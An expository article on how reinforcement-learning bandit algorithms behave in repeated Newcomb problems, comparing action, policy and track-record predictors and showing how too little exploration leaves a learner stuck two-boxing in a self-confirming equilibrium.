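# Exploration and the two-boxing equilibrium for reinforcement learners in repeated Newcomb problems

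## Newcomb's problem as something to be learned

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory about a choice that someone has already predicted. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Most writing about it concerns a person who knows the rules and chooses once. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives. Such a program can instead play the game repeatedly and learn only from its winnings. Some standard learning programs settle on the choice that earns them less. Whether they do depends a good deal on exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best.

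### The two boxes

A player faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the player's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The player knows all of this. Nozick also specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the player will choose at random, for example by tossing a coin. He repeated this rule in the comments that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974).

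The case for two-boxing rests on dominance, the principle that one should take an option that turns out better whatever the facts are. The player can no longer change what is in the opaque box. If the box holds the million, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and one-boxing brings $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing brings $1,000 and one-boxing brings nothing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who has seen inside the box and wants the player to do well. She would signal "take both" in either case, so the player can follow her advice without waiting for the signal.

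The case for one-boxing is based on expected reward. Suppose the player is 95% confident that the prediction is correct. One-boxing then has an expected reward of 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, and two-boxing has 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner's column worked out that one-boxing has the higher expected reward once the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing.

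Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause. Taking only one box cannot cause it to be full, so the theory recommends two-boxing. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that one performs it, and it recommends one-boxing. Philosophers have argued about the problem for more than fifty years without agreeing.

One-boxers often ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. The two-boxer in the essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* answers that the predictor rewards irrational dispositions and that it is too late to do anything about it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, causal decision theorists can accept that it is rational to become the one-boxing type before the predictor makes its forecast. Someone who plays once may never get the chance to do that. A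 program that plays thousands of rounds is forming a disposition the whole time, and the predictor responds to it. Both camps therefore have a reason to care which disposition the program ends up with, whatever they think of the single choice.

### A learner without the rules

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses smaller amounts than the standard problem. The opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expected one-boxing and 0 otherwise, and the transparent box always holds 5.

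| Action | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 15 | 5 |

Both arguments still hold with the new amounts. Two-boxing earns 5 more whichever choice was predicted. Yet when the predictor is correct, a player that always one-boxes earns 10 a round, while one that always two-boxes earns 5. The predictor does have to be more accurate than before for one-boxing to have the higher expected reward. If its forecasts are right with probability q, one-boxing has an expected reward of 10q and two-boxing has 5 + 10(1 − q), so one-boxing is better only when q is above 3/4. Bell and colleagues also leave out Nozick's rule about random choice, which would penalise any learner that the predictor expects to experiment.

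The learner receives none of this information. In each round it picks one of two actions and gets back a number, the reward. It isn't told that there is a predictor, or that a reward of 15 is 10 from one box plus 5 from the other. To the learner, the game looks like a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to find a good one by pulling levers, so researchers often call the actions "arms". For Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, the most important feature of such problems is that the learner sees only the reward of the action it took, not the reward it would have received for the other action.

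The learner's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks its action. With two actions a single number describes the policy: the probability p of one-boxing. The learner also keeps an action value, or Q-value, for each action, which is its running estimate of the reward that follows that action. After taking action a and receiving reward r, it updates the estimate:

Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α r

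Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the newest reward moves the estimate. The value of the other action stays where it was. Say the estimate for two-boxing stands at 5, α is 0.1, and a round of two-boxing brings 15. The new estimate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. If α is 1/n on the nth try of an action, Q(a) is simply the average of all the rewards that action has brought. A constant α gives more weight to recent rewards. (The Q-learning method that Bell and colleagues discuss has an extra term for rewards expected in later rounds. In their version of Newcomb's problem that term has weight zero, which leaves the rule above.)

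### Why a bandit needs exploration

The simplest way to use the estimates is greedy choice, which means always taking the action with the highest estimate. This can go wrong even without a predictor, as an example from Foster and Rakhlin shows. The first of two actions always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3/4. A greedy learner tries each action once, then always takes the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the second action gives 0 on its only trial. The learner then estimates its value at 0, never takes it again, and so never corrects the estimate. In every later round, it gets 1/4 less on average than it would by taking the second action.

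The figure of 1/4 slightly understates how often greedy choice gets stuck, because it counts only the runs in which the first trial fails. The average can also fall below 1/2 when a successful first trial is followed by a run of failures. With those runs included, the chance of getting stuck is 1/3 if the learner breaks ties in favour of the second action and 1/2 if it breaks them the other way.

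*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when greedy learners succeed, as they sometimes do, if they know in advance which combinations of average rewards are possible. They succeed if knowing the true average reward of an inferior action is always enough to show that it is inferior. For example, if the averages of two actions must add up to 1, a learner that measures one at 0.3 can infer that the other is 0.7. Without such a link, there is what the paper calls a decoy, a possible combination of average rewards in which the inferior action has its true average but is the best action available. For instance, if the first action always gives 1/2 and the second could average either 3/4 or 1/4, taking the first never reveals which. When there is a decoy, a greedy learner has some positive probability of choosing the inferior action forever.

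A small amount of experimenting need not prevent this. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) modelled a long line of users who share their results and each make a few decisions in a row. Each user may have a reason to experiment early, since the results can inform their later decisions. Even so, with positive probability the group gives up on the better action after a limited number of tries, and this is typical in their model, not just a worst case.

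### Ways to explore, and for how long

The usual remedy is to occasionally take the apparently worse action on purpose. In Bell and colleagues' convention, an ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate (the greedy action) with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks at random among the rest. If two-boxing has the highest estimate and ε is 0.1, the learner one-boxes in a tenth of all rounds. Foster and Rakhlin draw the random action from all the actions, including the greedy one, so with two actions the same ε produces half as many departures from the greedy action.

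The worse an action looks to a softmax learner, the less often the learner tries it. It takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where Q(a) is the action's estimated value and β is the temperature. If the estimates are 0 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, the learner one-boxes in about 27% of rounds at temperature 5 and about 0.7% at temperature 1. As the temperature falls toward zero, softmax approaches greedy choice.

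If a learner explores at a constant rate, its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the example with the sure 1/2, a learner with an ε of 0.1 that has correctly settled on the second action still takes the first action in a tenth of all rounds, so it keeps losing an average of 0.025 per round. If the number of rounds T is known in advance, a smaller ε does better. Foster and Rakhlin show that when ε shrinks roughly as the cube root of 1/T, the total loss grows only about as fast as T to the power 2/3, so the loss per round goes to zero as T increases. In practice the gain may be slight. The experiments in *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) use a fixed ε because an earlier empirical comparison found no practical advantage in lowering it over time.

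Analyses of where a learner ends up usually assume that its exploration rate falls toward zero but that it never stops exploring. Bell and colleagues call a learner "greedy in the limit" if the probability that it takes an action with the highest estimate goes to 1, and say that it "explores infinitely often" if it takes every action infinitely many times.

A learner can keep exploring forever even as its exploration rate falls to zero, provided the rate falls slowly enough. If ε is 1/t in round t, the expected number of exploratory rounds is about 7.5 in the first thousand and 14.4 in the first million, and it keeps growing without limit, though ever more slowly. If ε is 1/t², the expected number over all rounds is only about 1.6, and the learner eventually stops exploring. With softmax, the temperature must also fall slowly enough. If the gap between the two estimates stays at 5, a temperature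 of 5/ln t gives the worse action a probability of about 1/t, so exploration continues. A temperature of 1/t falls much too fast for exploration to continue forever.

In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner with both properties and a suitable learning rate takes the best action almost always in the limit. It keeps trying every action, so its estimate for each one approaches the true average. The schedule affects how much reward it collects along the way.

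This reasoning assumes that each action has an average reward that doesn't depend on how often the learner takes it, which need not be true in a repeated Newcomb problem. Bell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style the car has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and the results presumably favour careful driving. The manufacturer then puts many careful cars on the road. Drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start to cut them off, so journeys take much longer than the daily experiment suggested and some of the safety benefit disappears.

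One-boxing can mislead a learner in the opposite direction, by looking worse in a trial than it would be as a habit. A learner that nearly always two-boxes, and one-boxes in a single random round, may well find the opaque box empty because the predictor prepared it for a two-boxer. The resulting 0 correctly measures what one-boxing paid in that round. The learner can repeat the trial a million times at the same low rate without coming near the 10 per round that a habitual one-boxer earns. If the predictor had foreseen the random draw, the same trial would have paid 10. What kind of exploration, and how much of it, lets the learner find out that one-boxing pays?

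## What the predictor predicts

Writers use the name "Newcomb's problem" for at least three repeated games that have the same two boxes but differ in what the predictor bases its forecast on. An action predictor forecasts the learner's actual action, including exploratory ones. A policy predictor uses the learner's probability of one-boxing but has no access to the outcome of the random draw. A track-record predictor uses the learner's past choices. When the predictors are as accurate as possible, all three games soon pay 10 a round to a learner that always one-boxes and 5 to a learner that always two-boxes. Their payoffs differ only for a learner that sometimes one-boxes and sometimes two-boxes, as any exploring learner does.

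### Predicting the action

Suppose an action predictor is right with probability a, whichever action the learner takes. One-boxing then earns 10a on average and two-boxing earns 10(1 − a) + 5, hence the threshold of 0.75 for these amounts. With an accuracy of 0.9, for example, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 6. For other amounts, call the prize in the opaque box M and the sum in the transparent box K. One-boxing is better when aM is greater than (1 − a)M + K, or:

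a > 1/2 + K/(2M)

Only the ratio of the two amounts matters, which is why the threshold is as low as 0.5005 in the dollar version.

A predictor can be accurate overall and still give the learner no reason to one-box. If a learner two-boxes in 95% of rounds and the predictor always forecasts two-boxing, the predictor is right in 95% of rounds, yet one-boxing never earns anything. Radford Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) therefore requires the predictor to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. If the two accuracies differ, one-boxing is better when their sum exceeds 1 + K/M, which is 1.5 with the amounts used here. In the example, the accuracies are 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so their sum is only 1.

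Neither average reward depends on p, the learner's probability of one-boxing. The learner in effect faces two slot machines with fixed odds. One-boxing gives 10 with probability a and otherwise nothing, and two-boxing gives 15 with probability 1 − a and otherwise 5. A machine that filled the box after the learner's choice, with the same odds, would produce the same rewards as the predictor, which fills it before.

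To keep this up against a learner that explores, the predictor has to foresee the learner's random draws. It can do this for many programs, because their "random" numbers come from a fixed calculation that starts from a number called the seed. Anyone with the code and the seed can run the program and see its next action. Without the seed, or if the program uses physical noise, the predictor can at most work out the probability of each action from the code.

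### Predicting the policy

A policy predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, the learner's own probability of one-boxing. The learner's draw and the predictor's are independent, so the box is as likely to be full when the learner two-boxes as when it one-boxes. The average rewards are:

One-boxing: 10p

Two-boxing: 10p + 5

The policy value is the average over both actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each:

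p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The learner always gets the contents of the opaque box, worth 10p on average, and in a fraction 1 − p of rounds it also gets the 5 in the transparent box. Raising p by 0.1 therefore adds 1 to its average payoff from the opaque box and subtracts 0.5 from its average payoff from the transparent box.

| Probability of one-boxing, p | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | Policy value |
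|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing in every row, but the best policy is to always one-box. A learner whose policy is to one-box with certainty (p = 1) would get 15 from a single round of two-boxing. If it two-boxes regularly, p falls and both actions earn less.

A perfect action predictor gives the same policy values. One-boxing pays 10 and two-boxing pays 5, so a learner that one-boxes with probability p averages 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p. Someone who saw only the average winnings of different policies couldn't tell the two games apart. But to a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each action, one-boxing looks 5 better than two-boxing in this game and 5 worse in the other.

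Policy predictors and action predictors still give the same policy value when they are equally inaccurate. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy predictor with an adjustable accuracy a between 0.5 and 1. The predictor follows the learner's own odds with probability 2a − 1 and otherwise tosses a fair coin, so it forecasts one-boxing with probability (2a − 1)p + (1 − a). With the boxes used here, the policy value is 15 − 10a + (20a − 15)p, and an action predictor of accuracy a gives the same formula. Always one-boxing is therefore the best policy above an accuracy of 0.75, as before. But against the policy predictor, two-boxing still earns 5 more than one-boxing at any given p, so no learner would find this threshold by comparing the two actions.

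Aryal and colleagues put 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one, which lowers the threshold to 0.55. Their program picked the best policy both above and below the threshold. It did not need to explore, because they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and it calculated the value of each candidate policy directly.

### Newcomblike decision processes

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the learner's current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process, in which transitions and rewards can also depend on the learner's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses each action. Both models have a set of states, a set of actions and a discount factor for later rewards. The repeated game with a policy predictor is about the simplest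 Newcomblike decision process, with one state, two actions and a discount factor of zero.

Recommendation systems are an everyday example. A viewer may avoid a cat video for fear of being shown only cat videos afterwards, so the success of a recommendation depends partly on what the viewer believes about the system's policy.

Modeling an action predictor of fixed accuracy doesn't require the wider definition, because once you know the action, also knowing the policy doesn't help you predict the reward. Bell and colleagues point out in a footnote that most versions of Newcomb's problem have such a predictor, and that an ordinary Markov decision process can model them.

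Bell and colleagues mostly assume that rewards change continuously with the policy, so a tiny change in the action probabilities can't produce a jump in reward. They argue that this is realistic even for a predictor with access to the agent's source code. Calculating the exact probabilities from the code may be infeasible, but the predictor can always estimate them by running the program many times. A predictor that runs the program once, with fresh random numbers, and predicts the resulting action fills the box with probability p, the agent's probability of one-boxing.

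The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its samples. If it runs the program three times and goes with the majority, the box is full with probability 3p² − 2p³, and the best policy is to one-box about 91% of the time, for an average of about 10.2. Some two-boxing is worthwhile because a single two-boxing run out of three doesn't change the majority. If the predictor instead knows p exactly and fills the box whenever p is above one half, a learner with p = 0.51 gets a full box every time and averages 12.45. Moving p closer to one half earns slightly more, but at one half itself the box is empty, so there is no best policy. Bell and colleagues note that this can happen only when the rewards are discontinuous in the policy. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't randomise.

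Bell and colleagues use a Newcomblike decision process, which allows any reaction to the policy, including the confused reactions of human drivers to a cautious car. They don't treat the predictor as a second player in a game, because players in a game choose whatever is best for them. The predictor in Newcomb's problem also has no payoff of its own and just follows a rule.

### Predicting from the track record

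A simple track-record predictor fills the opaque box only if the learner's last k choices were all one-boxing. Let F be 1 if they were and 0 if not. One-boxing earns 10F and two-boxing earns 10F + 5, so two-boxing always earns 5 more in the round itself, as with a policy predictor. But a learner that has one-boxed for at least k rounds and then two-boxes once finds the box empty in each of the next k rounds. If it goes straight back to one-boxing, it gains 5 from two-boxing and loses 10 in each of those k rounds, or 10k in total.

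This game is also an ordinary Markov decision process if the state includes the length of the current run of one-boxing. A learner that could see this state and gave later rewards enough weight would have the information it needs. The learner considered so far does neither. It keeps one estimate per action, and each estimate combines rewards from rounds with a full box and rounds with an empty one.

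If the learner one-boxes at random with a fixed probability p, the last k choices were all one-boxing with probability p to the power k, and its average reward is:

10pᵏ + 5(1 − p)

For k = 1 this is 5 + 5p, the same as with a policy predictor. For longer records the averages differ. With k = 3, a learner that one-boxes half the time averages 3.75, less than the 5 it would get by always two-boxing. To average more than 5, it has to one-box in more than about 71% of rounds, or about 93% with k = 10. A learner that starts out always two-boxing therefore earns less at first as it one-boxes more often, whereas with a policy predictor every small increase in one-boxing raises its average.

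### What an exploratory one-boxing reveals

Suppose a learner currently prefers two-boxing but one-boxes in a random tenth of rounds. The table gives its average rewards against a perfect action predictor, a policy predictor that fills the box with probability p, and a track-record predictor with k = 3.

| Predictor | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | Learner's overall average | Always one-boxing would earn |
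|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 10 | 5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Policy | 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Track-record | 0.01 | 5.01 | 4.51 | 10 |

A single exploratory round of one-boxing against the action predictor shows what the learner would earn by one-boxing habitually. If the predictor is only 90% accurate, the learner needs a few more trials to average out the mistakes, but those trials still measure the payoff of habitual one-boxing.

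Against the policy predictor, the exploratory rounds accurately measure something less useful, which is how much one-boxing earns a learner that one-boxes a tenth of the time. Exploring in a fifth of rounds instead would raise the average for one-boxing from 1 to 2, and for two-boxing from 6 to 7. The comparison between the actions comes out the same at any rate of exploration. The useful evidence is in the overall average, which rises from 5.5 to 6, and a learner that scores only actions makes no use of that. (This is the root of the convergence results of Bell and colleagues.)

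Against the track-record predictor, a learner that one-boxes in an isolated round always earns 0, because the record before that round contains two-boxing. The learner would have to one-box three times in a row, earning 0 each time, before one-boxing in a fourth round earned 10. Exploration by single random actions seldom produces such a run.

### Which game is Newcomb's problem?

Bell and colleagues prefer the policy predictor as a model for AI because, they argue, an AI system can at least act pseudo-randomly, while someone who knows its source code can predict its action probabilities. This is a good reason only if the random seed is secret. A predictor that has the seed could predict the action itself, so a detail as minor as access to the random number generator can determine which game a program is in.

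*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) defines Newcomblike problems as those in which parts of the environment, called dependants, have policies that are functions of the agent's policy. A dependant with exactly the same policy as the agent counts as a copy. If the copy draws its own action at random from that policy, and the box is full when the copy one-boxes, then the copy acts as a policy predictor.

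Neal's definition is much narrower. He lists thirteen conditions for a valid Newcomb problem, and a learning program fails at least two. The participants must be human, though he briefly considers AI participants. They must also care only about the money from a single episode, which he thinks probably means that nobody can play twice. Someone who expects to play again has an ordinary causal reason to take one box, since it may improve the next prediction, so the problem no longer tests the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* also stipulates that the predictor, Omega, never plays with anyone more than once.

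Neal also requires that, given the player's action, nothing else the player knows should change the probability that the prediction is correct. An action predictor satisfies this condition. Neal gives an example in which randomising violates it. Half of the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the groups apart but can't foresee the draws. It forecasts each group's likelier choice and is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 knows that the forecast was one-boxing, so they know it is right if they draw one-boxing and wrong if they draw two-boxing. A policy predictor fails the condition in the same way whenever the learner explores.

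Nozick's rule that the box stays empty for anyone who randomises seems to Neal as arbitrary as leaving it empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. Instead of forbidding randomising, he considers a weaker condition, under which only the overall accuracy has to stay the same.

The track-record predictor does worst on this test, because a player who remembers the last k rounds can work out what the box contains. Neal objects on the same grounds to a published story in which a philosophy student can infer from the predictor's only question that her box is empty. He considers this essentially the same as the version with two transparent boxes, where many supporters of both decision theories would take both boxes.

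Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, finds the original problem ambiguous between a single game and a repeated one. In Nozick (1969), *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, the predictor has never, as far as the player knows, been wrong about the player's choices, and has often been right about other people in the same situation. Schmidt-Petri builds on David Lewis's argument that Newcomb's problem is a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One-boxing corresponds to cooperating. Schmidt-Petri concludes that a player should take both boxes if the game happens once and one box if it repeats indefinitely, and that one-boxers and two-boxers may be picturing different games.

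Neal's restriction makes sense for his purpose of testing theories of what a person should do in a single choice. How a learner fares in repeated play can't settle that question. But his restriction doesn't make repeated games irrelevant, because a program that learns from its rewards can only encounter the problem in that form.

Part of the disagreement is about what a choice is evidence of. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, distinguish two ways for an evidential agent to plan over several steps. It can treat only its next action as evidence about hidden facts, which they sum up as "what I do next", or its whole future policy, which they sum up as "the kind of agent I am". The two are the same in a one-step problem, and both lead to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

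An agent that considers its whole policy and one that considers only its next action behave differently in an example about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Each agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. The first agent notes at the start that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as a sign that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The second does not have this evidence yet, so it goes to the doctor. Treating one's policy as evidence is therefore not always an improvement.

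Everitt and colleagues consider only policies without randomness. In a single round of Newcomb's problem, choosing such a policy is the same as choosing an action. When the learner randomises and the predictor knows the odds, the distinction between policy and action matters even in one round. For a fixed p, two-boxing earns 5 more reward than one-boxing, but policies with a higher p earn more on average.

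Claims about how reinforcement learners behave in Newcomb's problem can seem to conflict when they don't specify what the predictor predicts. In a comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy criticised decision theorists for assuming a model of the world without asking how an agent could learn it. She argued that any reinforcement learner will come to one-box in the repeated problem, because one-boxing gets it the money and it learns to treat its choice as the cause. Bell and colleagues prove that a common type of learner cannot settle on one-boxing, but their proof concerns a policy predictor, whereas Kosoy's claim fits an action predictor if the learner explores enough. In the same discussion, Kosoy observed that the problem is harder if the predictor responds to the agent's probabilities, because the agent would struggle to learn this from experience.

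## How too little exploration leaves a learner two-boxing

Against an action predictor, a learner usually needs only a few rounds of one-boxing to learn that it earns more than two-boxing, so the simplest way to fail is to never play those rounds.

### A greedy learner, round by round

Suppose the action predictor is perfect, so one-boxing always earns 10 and two-boxing always earns 5. A greedy learner starts with both estimates at 0 and has a learning rate of 0.1. The estimates tie in round 1, and the learner happens to two-box.

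| Round | Choice | Reward | Estimate for one-boxing afterwards | Estimate for two-boxing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two-boxing | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Two-boxing | 5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Two-boxing | 5 | 0 | 1.36 |
| 50 | Two-boxing | 5 | 0 | 4.97 |

The estimate for two-boxing climbs towards 5, while the estimate for one-boxing stays at 0 because the learner only updates the action it took. It therefore two-boxes forever and earns 5 a round, though 10 was available every time. If it had one-boxed in round 1, it would have one-boxed forever for the same reason.

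The greedy learner in Foster and Rakhlin's example gave up on the better action after an unlucky trial. This learner fails without an unlucky trial because it never tries the better action. An imperfect predictor makes the failure slightly more likely. With an accuracy of 0.9, a learner that starts by one-boxing has a 10% chance of earning 0, which leaves the estimates tied again. If the learner breaks ties with a fair coin, it ends up two-boxing in about 53% of runs, compared with 50% under a perfect predictor.

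Some learners can get stuck on one action without estimating the value of each action. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes a model by Börgers and Sarin in which a reward directly raises the probability of repeating the action that brought it. These adjustments don't shrink over time, and the learner has a positive probability of settling permanently on the wrong action. In Newcomb's problem, the reward of 5 from two-boxing would make the learner more likely to two-box again, even though one-boxing pays more.

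### Starting with high estimates

One remedy that needs no randomness is to start both estimates at 20, which is higher than any possible reward. Whichever action the learner takes, the reward is below the estimate and lowers it, so the other action soon looks better. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learner switches back and forth until it has two-boxed 11 times and one-boxed 36 times. By then the estimate for two-boxing is about 9.7. The estimate for one-boxing can't fall below 10, so the learner one-boxes from then on.

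With a perfect predictor, the starting estimates can be much less optimistic and still prevent the lock-in. If both start at 6, a first round of two-boxing lowers the two-boxing estimate to 5.9. The learner then one-boxes, which raises the one-boxing estimate to 6.4, and it never two-boxes again. The same happens whenever both estimates start at the same value above 5, while a starting value below 5 allows the lock-in.

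High starting values make a learner try every action early, but it may still draw the wrong conclusion from a few trials and never check it. If its estimates are plain averages, the first trial of an action replaces the starting value completely. Against a predictor with an accuracy of 0.9, the first trial of one-boxing earns 0 in a tenth of runs. Two-boxing never earns less than 5, so in those runs a greedy learner two-boxes forever.

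### Continuing to explore

If the learner from the table has an exploration rate of 0.1, it takes the apparently worse action in a tenth of rounds. Each time it tries one-boxing, it earns a reward of 10 and its estimate for one-boxing rises, from 0 to 1, then to 1.9, and so on. This estimate usually passes the estimate for two-boxing on the seventh trial, after about 70 rounds. From then on, the learner one-boxes in nine rounds out of ten and averages a reward of 9.5 per round.

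With plain averages, one trial is enough, which makes the effect of different exploration rates easy to calculate. Suppose the learner two-boxes in round 1 and afterwards explores with probability 1/t in round t. The chance that it still hasn't tried one-boxing by round T is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/3) × … × (1 − 1/T) = 1/T

That is 1% after 100 rounds and 0.1% after 1,000, so the learner is certain to escape eventually. But the average time to escape is infinite, because a small share of runs take extremely long.

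If the exploration rate falls as 1/t², the product of the probabilities of not exploring in each round approaches 1/2, so half of the learners that start by two-boxing never try one-boxing.

When the predictor makes mistakes, a learner that explores at a rate of 1/t may need several trials of one-boxing, and these become increasingly rare. If a learner that prefers two-boxing tries one-boxing in round t, it has an even chance of not trying it again before round 2t. Still, it tries both actions infinitely often, so its averages approach the true values.

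With a perfect predictor, the learner loses 5 relative to always one-boxing each time it two-boxes. At an exploration rate of 1/t, the expected number of two-boxing rounds up to round T is 2H − 2 + 1/T, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T. About H of these rounds come before the learner first tries one-boxing, and the rest are later experiments with two-boxing. Since H grows like the natural logarithm of T, the expected total loss is roughly 10 ln T − 4.

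| Learner that two-boxes in round 1 | Expected loss in 1,000 rounds | Expected loss in 1,000,000 rounds | Loss per round over the million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,000 | 5,000,000 | 5 |
| Explores at a fixed rate of 0.1 | about 545 | about 500,000 | 0.5 |
| Explores at a rate of 1/t | about 65 | about 134 | 0.00013 |

With an exploration rate of 1/t, the total loss grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so the loss per round goes to zero. A learner with a fixed rate finds one-boxing sooner on average, after about ten rounds, but then keeps losing half a unit per round to experiments from which it learns nothing more.

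### Self-confirming equilibrium

In what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, people can stay with a mistake because they never do anything that would reveal it. Levine and Fudenberg's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993) defines this as a situation in which each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens in play. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if players acted differently.

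The greedy learner meets both conditions once its estimates have settled at 5 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing. Two-boxing is the better choice according to those estimates, and the estimate for two-boxing is correct because the predictor foresees two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. Only the estimate for one-boxing is wrong, and the learner never one-boxes. Any one-boxing estimate below 5 would have the same effect. The conditions apply only to the learner, since the predictor isn't a player in its own right. The learner is then in the simplest form of the two-boxing equilibrium, and no new data will change its behaviour.

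The two-boxing equilibrium isn't a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, because that requires correct beliefs even about actions that nobody takes. A learner that correctly estimated the payoff of one-boxing at 10 would one-box.

Self-confirming equilibrium is a slightly loose fit for this learner, which has no beliefs about a predictor, only a value estimate for each of its two actions. But Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, note that learners that track only rewards can behave very much like players with explicit beliefs.

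The same paper explains why a government's mistaken belief that a policy is bad lasts longer than a mistaken belief that one is good. The government adopts a policy it thinks is good and sees the results, but it never adopts one it thinks is bad, so it gets no evidence against its view. High starting estimates helped the greedy learner for the same reason. A learner that overrates one-boxing tries it and corrects the estimate, but one that underrates it may never correct the mistake.

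Occasional exceptions don't always help. In an invented example in the paper, an international agency wants two countries to grant monopolies to foreign investors. Now and then one country refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other. The agency's economists conclude that refusing brings a country nothing, whereas granting a monopoly brings an average of 3.3. If both countries refused together, the investor would stay and each country's total would be 4. The data never show this, because in the example the two countries never refuse at the same time. (A policy predictor causes similar trouble for a learner that explores single actions.)

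Whether a player chooses to experiment depends partly on patience. Suppose a player knows that two-boxing yields 5, and believes that one-boxing always yields 10 with probability x and otherwise yields 0. Compared with two-boxing, trying one-boxing once loses 5 if it yields 0, and gains 5 in this and every later round if it yields 10. A player who cares only about the current round should try it if x is above 1/2. If each later round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, x need only be above about 9%, and with a factor of 0.99, above about 1%. An ε-greedy learner doesn't make this calculation and experiments as much as its designer chooses.

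### Does doing what worked lead to one-boxing?

A learner that explores enough against an action predictor ends up doing what evidential decision theory recommends. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, argues that this holds for Newcomb-like problems in general. The learner follows the "law of effect", which means that in a new problem it does what was followed by high rewards in similar earlier problems. Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove but says people often find it surprising.

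Spelled out for a repeated problem, the argument needs four premises:

1. For each option, the learner averages the rewards that followed it.
2. The learner keeps trying every option.
3. The probability of each reward, given the option taken, stays the same from round to round.
4. Apart from its experiments, the learner takes the option with the highest average.

If the learner keeps trying every option and the probabilities don't change, each option's average reward approaches the expected reward given that option. Evidential decision theory ranks options by this expected reward, so the learner comes to choose what the theory recommends.

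The premise that the learner keeps trying every option is easy to overlook. The greedy learner in the first table satisfies the other three premises and does what has worked well in the past, yet it two-boxes forever. Bell and colleagues include the necessary restriction when they say that such learners converge to the best of the policies they consider. In their account, the learner may also assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. This matters with a policy predictor, because the reward for a single action changes as the learner changes its habits, so the premise of constant probabilities fails.

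The learner averages the rewards that followed each action, whether or not the action caused them. Suppose an action predictor with 90% accuracy has been right in 90 of the learner's 100 trials of each action.

| Action | Rounds with a full box | Rounds with an empty box | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 90, earning 10 each | 10, earning 0 each | 9 |
| Two-boxing | 10, earning 15 each | 90, earning 5 each | 6 |

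A causal decision theorist would compare the actions separately for full and empty boxes, and two-boxing earned 5 more in both cases. The learner compares the overall averages, which favour one-boxing by 3. More exploration would make both comparisons more precise but would not narrow the gap between them.

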